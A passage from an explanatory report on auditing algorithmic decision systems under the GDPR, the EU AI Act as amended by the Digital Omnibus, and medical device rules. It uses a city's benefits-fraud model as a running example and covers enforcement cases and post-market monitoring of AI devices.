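The city first needs a legal basis, which for a public body would probably be its public task under Article 6(1)(e). A private company would more often rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f). The city should mention audits in its privacy notice. It also needs to check that national benefits law allows it to request bank statements from the 300 unflagged people in its sample, since nobody suspects them of anything. If the law doesn't allow this, investigators may have to work from the papers they already hold, and they will miss some errors.

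Ethnicity and health are harder to audit because Article 9 generally prohibits the use of data about them, as well as data about religion and several other matters, unless an exception applies. To check whether postcodes are acting as a proxy for ethnic origin, an auditor needs to know or estimate each applicant's origin. Estimating it from surnames doesn't avoid the ban, because the Court of Justice has held that the ban also covers sensitive information inferred indirectly. Nationality isn't on the Article 9 list, which is one reason audits often use it instead.

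*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, added a new exception for bias testing to the AI Act as Article 4a. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use sensitive data to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that they can't do this effectively with other data, including synthetic data. The article's second paragraph, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the permission to deployers such as the city and to other AI systems, for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination.

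The European Commission had proposed a weaker test of simple necessity. In January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, asked lawmakers to keep the strict test, National Law Review reports. Lawmakers kept it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's article *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The second paragraph also makes clear that it creates no duty to look for bias.

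Whether sensitive data are strictly necessary depends on what the city wants to find out. It can test whether a foreign-sounding surname raises the score by using pairs of invented applications that differ only in surname, which requires no data on anyone's real ethnic origin. But it needs information about real applicants to find out whether the model wrongly flags more people from one ethnic group. The city should write down this reasoning before it collects any data.

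Article 5(1)(c) also requires the city to collect no more data than it needs, but an audit can collect too little to be useful. Suppose 40 of the 200 flagged applicants in the sample belong to an ethnic minority, and about 70% of flags are wrong in both groups. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 16 percentage points, so the auditor could easily miss a gap of 10 points. Checking all 800 flagged applications would cut the margin to about 8 points. If the city can't afford that, it may be better not to collect ethnic origin yet, because doing so would intrude on 200 people's privacy without producing a useful answer.

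Storage limits create a similar conflict. Under Article 5(1)(e), the city may keep identifiable data only as long as its purpose requires. Deleting everything after a month would protect privacy but destroy the evidence before most appeals ended. Keeping everything for ten years "for audits" would be hard to justify. The city could set a different period for each kind of record:

- It deletes ethnic origin as soon as the auditor has calculated and checked the group totals.
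- It keeps inputs, scores and findings until the appeals are over and the auditor has closed the finding.
- It keeps the totals indefinitely, after merging any groups so small that a reader could recognise someone.
- It rebuilds the 60 paper applications in its regression test as invented ones with the same blank rent field.

The checklist covers whether the controller has a policy for keeping a sample of training data for audits, and whether it has worked out how large the sample should be.

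Organizations can also use privacy law as an excuse to refuse outside auditors, although auditors often don't need the records themselves. Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them only totals. An auditor who needs individual cases could see them with names replaced by numbers, in an office where nobody can copy them. Those records are still personal data for the city, because it can match the numbers to names. An auditor who works on the city's instructions is a processor. A journalist or researcher who decides what to investigate is usually a controller and needs a separate legal basis.

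### What authorities can inspect and punish

Data protection authorities can investigate without being invited. Under Article 58, they can carry out data protection audits, demand information from controllers and processors, and obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment. They can also order changes to the processing or ban it. Galdon Clavell notes that an inspection may differ from an organisation's own audit, because the authority may be collecting evidence of an infringement and can examine only the processing of personal data.

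Fines for breaching Articles 25, 28, 32 or 35 can reach €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Articles 5, 9 and 22, the limits are €20 million or 4%. Each country decides whether authorities can fine public bodies, and in Germany they generally can't. An order to stop using the model may be a stronger threat to the city than a fine.

An Italian decision comes closest to imposing a duty to audit outputs. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms that rated riders and assigned their work. The authority found that the company lacked adequate safeguards to ensure accurate and fair results, and had no procedures for riders to get human intervention or contest a decision. It ordered Foodinho to check periodically that the algorithms' results were correct. In 2024, it found further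 breaches and fined the company €5 million.

The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million in 2022 over a list of people with signs of possible fraud. More than 270,000 people were on the list, many of them wrongly. Of the fine, €750,000 was for inaccurate and outdated data, and €450,000 was for waiting more than a year to ask the administration's data protection officer about the data protection impact assessment. The list wasn't an AI system, but any model that adds people to such a list would create the same problem faster.

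The British regulator fined the hotel company Marriott £18.4 million under the GDPR in 2020, partly for failing to monitor accounts and databases properly. Hackers had entered the systems of Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott later bought, in 2014, and nobody noticed until 2018. Each of these three decisions also involved other violations, and none establishes how often a controller has to check. But they show that authorities will punish missing or late checks, including, in the Italian order, checks on an algorithm's results.

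### Changes under negotiation

Some of these rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. The package's changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but its data protection changes are still under negotiation. According to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), the Commission's version of Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop that change.

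The member states agreed on their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. The Commission had proposed that data needn't count as personal merely because they could be used to identify someone. That could have made it easier to share records in which codes replace names with auditors, but also with companies that wanted them for other purposes. The Council would instead add rules on this replacement, which is called pseudonymisation.

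Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council's text would let companies train AI on personal data if they have a legitimate interest, and would give people a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. If the text becomes law, a vendor may find it easier to justify reusing logs, though the city would still need a legal basis for handing them over.

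The European Parliament still has to agree on its position before negotiating with the Council. Rudl gives February 2027 as the expected date, but that may slip. The Swedish business federation's *Digital Omnibus* (Svenskt Näringsliv, 2026) reported in December that Parliament's talks had paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split. *Ranking*, by the privacy organisation noyb, analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and electronic privacy, so the final text could differ considerably from the Council's. A city that signs a three-year contract now should base it on the current GDPR and include a clause for reopening the data protection terms if the law changes.

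## What the EU AI Act and medical device rules require after release

Unlike the GDPR, the EU AI Act treats the city's model as a product. As with medical devices, the maker has to check the product before selling it and keep monitoring it afterwards. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The city's model is probably one of them. The vendor can't avoid these duties by calling the score a preparatory step, because the Act's exception for such steps doesn't cover systems that profile people.

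### From the first assessment to the next one

Before release, the provider carries out a conformity assessment under Article 43 to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For a benefits system, the vendor does this itself, and no outside body has to confirm the result. Several further duties then connect the assessment to the system's use:

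| Article | Who acts | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Vendor | Keep revising the analysis of risks, using data from monitoring |
| 12 | Vendor | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 19 and 26(6) | Vendor and city | Keep the logs each of them controls for at least six months |
| 26(5) | City | Monitor the system as the vendor's instructions describe, and pass on relevant information |
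| 72 | Vendor | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use, following a written plan |
| 73 | Vendor | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. It is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. Suppose the vendor's original documents provide for retraining every three months with the same inputs, and for releasing a new version only if at least half of its flags are right in every district. A routine update within those limits needs no new assessment. If the vendor adds postcodes as an input without having planned to, the system probably needs one, because postcodes could introduce bias.

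If the city makes such a change itself, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Digital Omnibus specifies what the original vendor must then give the city, including technical documents, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing (Official Journal of the European Union). A vendor can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, unless the system was high-risk from the start.

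### Following one blank field to the authority

Suppose all these duties already apply, and a clerk leaves the rent field blank on a paper form on 3 March.

1. The model receives a rent of zero and flags the applicant. The system logs the event, as the vendor designed it to. But the Act prescribes the contents of logs only for certain biometric systems, so the vendor's log might contain the score and not the rent. The entry may also be gone by mid-September if both sides keep logs for only six months.
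2. In July, the city's auditor compares the logged inputs with the paper forms and finds 60 such cases. The city informs the vendor. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it also has to inform the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) and suspend the system.
3. The vendor investigates whether the fault caused a serious incident. The definition includes serious harm to someone's health, even if the harm is indirect, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A late payment alone may not qualify. It would if an applicant couldn't afford medicine and ended up in hospital, or if the fault amounted to unlawful discrimination because paper forms came mostly from one ethnic minority.
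4. If the vendor finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, it has to report immediately. The limit is 15 days after the vendor or, where applicable, the city learned of the incident. Jones Walker, a law firm, notes that the limits range from two to 15 days depending on the type of incident. A death shortens the limit to ten days. Before informing the authority, the vendor mustn't alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, so it should save a copy of the faulty data feed before repairing it.
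5. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it also informs the public bodies that protect them, such as an equality body.
6. The vendor adds missing answers to its risk analysis and checks whether other customers have the same fault. The repair probably isn't a substantial modification, since it returns the system to the state the vendor assessed.

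If the vendor had built the system on its own general-purpose model, it would usually report to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The Omnibus introduced that route.

The third step is the weakest, because the vendor decides whether its own product caused a serious incident. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring the city, as deployer, to report any serious incident it identifies to the vendor first and then to the authority. The city can therefore report an incident that the vendor would rather treat as a complaint, though it too may be reluctant to report a fault in a system it chose.

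Draft guidance could make this decision easier. The European Commission announced a draft and a reporting form in September 2025 (*AI Act*, 2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, the draft clarifies what counts as a serious incident and how the duty fits with other reporting laws. The firm expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared.

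### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III because the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, like the city's, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

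| Duty | Status in December 2026 for a system like the city's |
|---|---|
| Risk management, logs and the city's monitoring (Articles 9, 12, 19 and 26) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | The procedure is in force, but the requirements it tests are postponed |
| Monitoring plan and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but hard to apply |

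The last row needs explaining because Articles 72 and 73 are in a separate chapter that the Omnibus didn't postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of digital laws, therefore treats both as applicable since August to high-risk systems in certain regulated products, which follows from the dates in the text. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, and the monitoring plan is supposed to check compliance with requirements that don't apply yet. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when the main rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. An authority would therefore struggle to punish a vendor today for having no plan.

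It would have the power to try, since national authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), although some countries still had to set up an authority. The city already has a smaller duty to support its caseworkers in learning enough about AI to use the system.

The exemption for older systems could delay compliance much longer. If the vendor sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same design under the old conditions. Systems intended for public authorities, including the city's, must still comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool for private companies has no final deadline and could stay exempt as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives its vendor a reason not to improve an outdated model, since a major improvement would trigger all the duties at once.

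The Commission's template for monitoring plans doesn't seem to exist yet. The original Act required a binding template by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance that includes a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. According to a Council of the European Union document, the aim is to give providers more flexibility. Guidelines on monitoring and on substantial modifications are also still in preparation, according to a text on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange documents. A vendor that writes a plan now has to choose its own measures and may have to rewrite the plan in a year.

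### A plan written by the company that can't see the results

It makes sense in one respect for the provider to write the plan, because it can compare cases from all its customers. Suppose a rare fault harms two applicants in each of the 30 cities that use the vendor's model. Each city may put its two cases down to bad luck, but the vendor, if it hears about them, has 60 cases with the same cause. The vendor can also repair the model for everyone at once.

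The vendor may never learn which flags were wrong, because the city holds the investigators' findings. If the rent fault was there from the first day, the share of applications flagged could stay at 8% for six months. Tracking only that share would make the system look stable, even though 70% of the flags were wrong. Article 72 lets the vendor use data from deployers, but Article 26 requires the city to send information only "where relevant", and no rule obliges it to report the outcome of every investigation.

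The city and the vendor can close most of this gap in their contract. Each month, the city could tell the vendor how many flags it checked and how many were correct, such as 33 and 10, broken down by type of form and model version. That would reveal the problem without sending the vendor anyone's file, which also makes it easier to comply with the GDPR. The vendor should write down what it will do if fewer than half of the checked flags are correct, because Article 72 sets no such limit.

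Outsiders will still see little of this monitoring, because the plan is part of the technical documentation, which authorities can demand but applicants normally can't. A vendor could set itself easy targets, meet them every month and never have to publish the results. The Act's monitoring is therefore closer to a manufacturer's quality control than to an independent audit.

### Certificates that depend on a continuous audit

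Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, wants to replace occasional assessments with continuous ones. Its paper *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* argues that audits every six to twelve months leave long periods in which nobody knows whether a changing system still complies.

Its procedure first turns the system's risks into measurable quality requirements. Software then collects evidence throughout the model's development and use, including data sets, model parameters, performance figures and indicators of robustness. It converts the evidence to a common format and passes it to outside auditors through a standard interface. The auditors assess the evidence continuously and report to an authority, which issues or revokes the certificate.

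For the city's model, the requirement might be that no more than 1% of rents arrive as zero. If the share rose to 4% after a change to the form, the auditors would know the next day and could warn the authority before many payments were late. Under the Act's own procedure, the vendor's declaration of conformity would stay in place until somebody noticed the problem.

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, make a related case for automation but don't discuss Fraunhofer's proposal. They argue that human assessors are too slow because a system may have changed by the time they finish. They imagine one program, the Inspector, that checks a system against the law, and another, the Mechanic, that fixes the problems the Inspector finds. They also cite an estimate that compliance with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of a system's cost.

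Marino and Lane's conditions for the Inspector also show what could go wrong with a continuous certificate. The program needs current information on everything that affects compliance. If something is missing, it may classify an unlawful system as lawful, which Marino and Lane consider the worse kind of error. It also has to verify data from untrusted companies, sometimes without seeing the data, which remains an open research problem.

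The first objection applies to Fraunhofer's list of evidence, which covers the data and the model well but doesn't mention caseworkers' decisions or appeals. The city could start refusing everyone the model flags, and the certificate would remain valid. The evidence also comes from the company that wants to keep the certificate. An outside auditor who receives only what the vendor's software sends can check the calculations but may not notice that the software leaves out paper forms.

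Automatic revocation would also be risky, because a nightly check will sometimes raise a false alarm, which could leave 30 cities without a system the next morning. It would be safer for an alarm to start a human review with a short deadline, and for the authority to revoke the certificate only if the review confirms the fault.

The proposal also only partly fits the AI Act. Where the Act requires an outside body to certify a system, that body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and continuous evidence would help it decide whether to do so. The Act doesn't require outside certification for benefits systems, so lawmakers would have to add that requirement, or the city could demand certification in its contract.

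### Medical devices

Medical regulators have more experience monitoring products after approval. In the United States, manufacturers have had to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices since 1984. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires a monitoring plan, regular safety reports for all but the lowest-risk devices, and incident reports within 15 days, or ten days if someone dies. The AI Act sets very similar deadlines. To avoid double reporting, makers of AI medical devices will report harm to health under the device rules and only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act.

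Incident reports work best when a failure is obvious, such as when a pump stops. If an AI system misses a tumour, the scan looks normal, and the doctor may not find out about the tumour for a year. Even then, people might not connect the late diagnosis with the software.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles updates in a way that resembles the AI Act's provision for planned changes. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of a tool that detects collapsed lungs could plan to retrain it for new X-ray machines, as long as the retrained tool still found at least 90% of cases in a fresh test set. If the FDA had authorised the tool only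 for adults, the maker would need a new application to extend its use to children.

Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that a telehealth industry group wants the FDA to use change plans for generative AI too. That will be harder if a manufacturer rents its language model from another company, because the manufacturer can't describe changes that the other company hasn't announced. Change plans also rely on tests before each update, so they don't replace measurements in hospitals.

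Those measurements matter more because many devices reach hospitals with little evidence of how they affect patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a link to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had been evaluated on patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Some devices, such as software that sharpens images, may not need a trial that measures deaths. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, also concludes that buyers shouldn't treat market authorisation as enough evidence that a tool is safe and fair in their own hospital.

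The FDA is now paying for some of the missing measurements. On 3 December 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice (ECRI, 2026). It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data from the devices' use, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports, according to Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026). This would give the public outside evidence, which the AI Act's monitoring plans won't provide. But hospitals that volunteer may check their software more carefully than others, so the results could look better than performance across the country. The project also gives ECRI no power to withdraw a device.

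Finding errors will be difficult even in well-run hospitals. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% weren't sure whether they had. About 9% reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody counted the correct outputs, but the number of unsure answers suggests that voluntary reports will miss many errors.

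Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US all spent the year shifting oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use, with conditional authorisations and monitoring duties. He expects patients to benefit only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring. In Great Britain, stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025. Yesil also reports draft guidance that would limit five AI tools for prostate cancer scans to a two-year trial in the UK's National Health Service.

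The Omnibus lets the bodies that already certify medical devices also assess compliance with the AI Act's requirements, if they meet certain conditions and apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements where device law protects people equally well, but it can't limit the duties to monitor and report in Articles 72 and 73.

### Who watches after launch

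Rules for manufacturers don't specify who in a hospital checks an AI system's outputs. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in which laws exist but nobody has clearly assigned the work of monitoring and correcting clinical AI. Its cases include the Epic sepsis model and a cost-based risk score that disadvantaged Black patients.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, gives a much-simplified account of a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. None of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, though nearly all had involved clinicians during development and testing. Yesil doesn't name the review or its researchers, so readers can't check how they chose the studies or what they counted as "formal".

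Yesil overstates the finding by concluding that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. A hospital may have a monitoring committee that its researchers didn't mention, particularly if their paper was about building the model. With only 12 studies, finding no formal oversight would also be compatible with up to about 22% of such projects having it, even if the studies were a random sample and their reports complete. The finding is still a reason for concern, because a hospital that wanted to copy a working arrangement would have found none described in these studies.

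Hospitals can start monitoring deployed systems before researchers agree on a model for doing so. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker of ECRI advises buyers to agree on how to notice failures and who may withdraw a device from use. For a sepsis model, a hospital could have a doctor review 50 random cases a month, including patients the model didn't flag, and authorise the senior doctor on duty to switch off the alerts at night without first calling the vendor.
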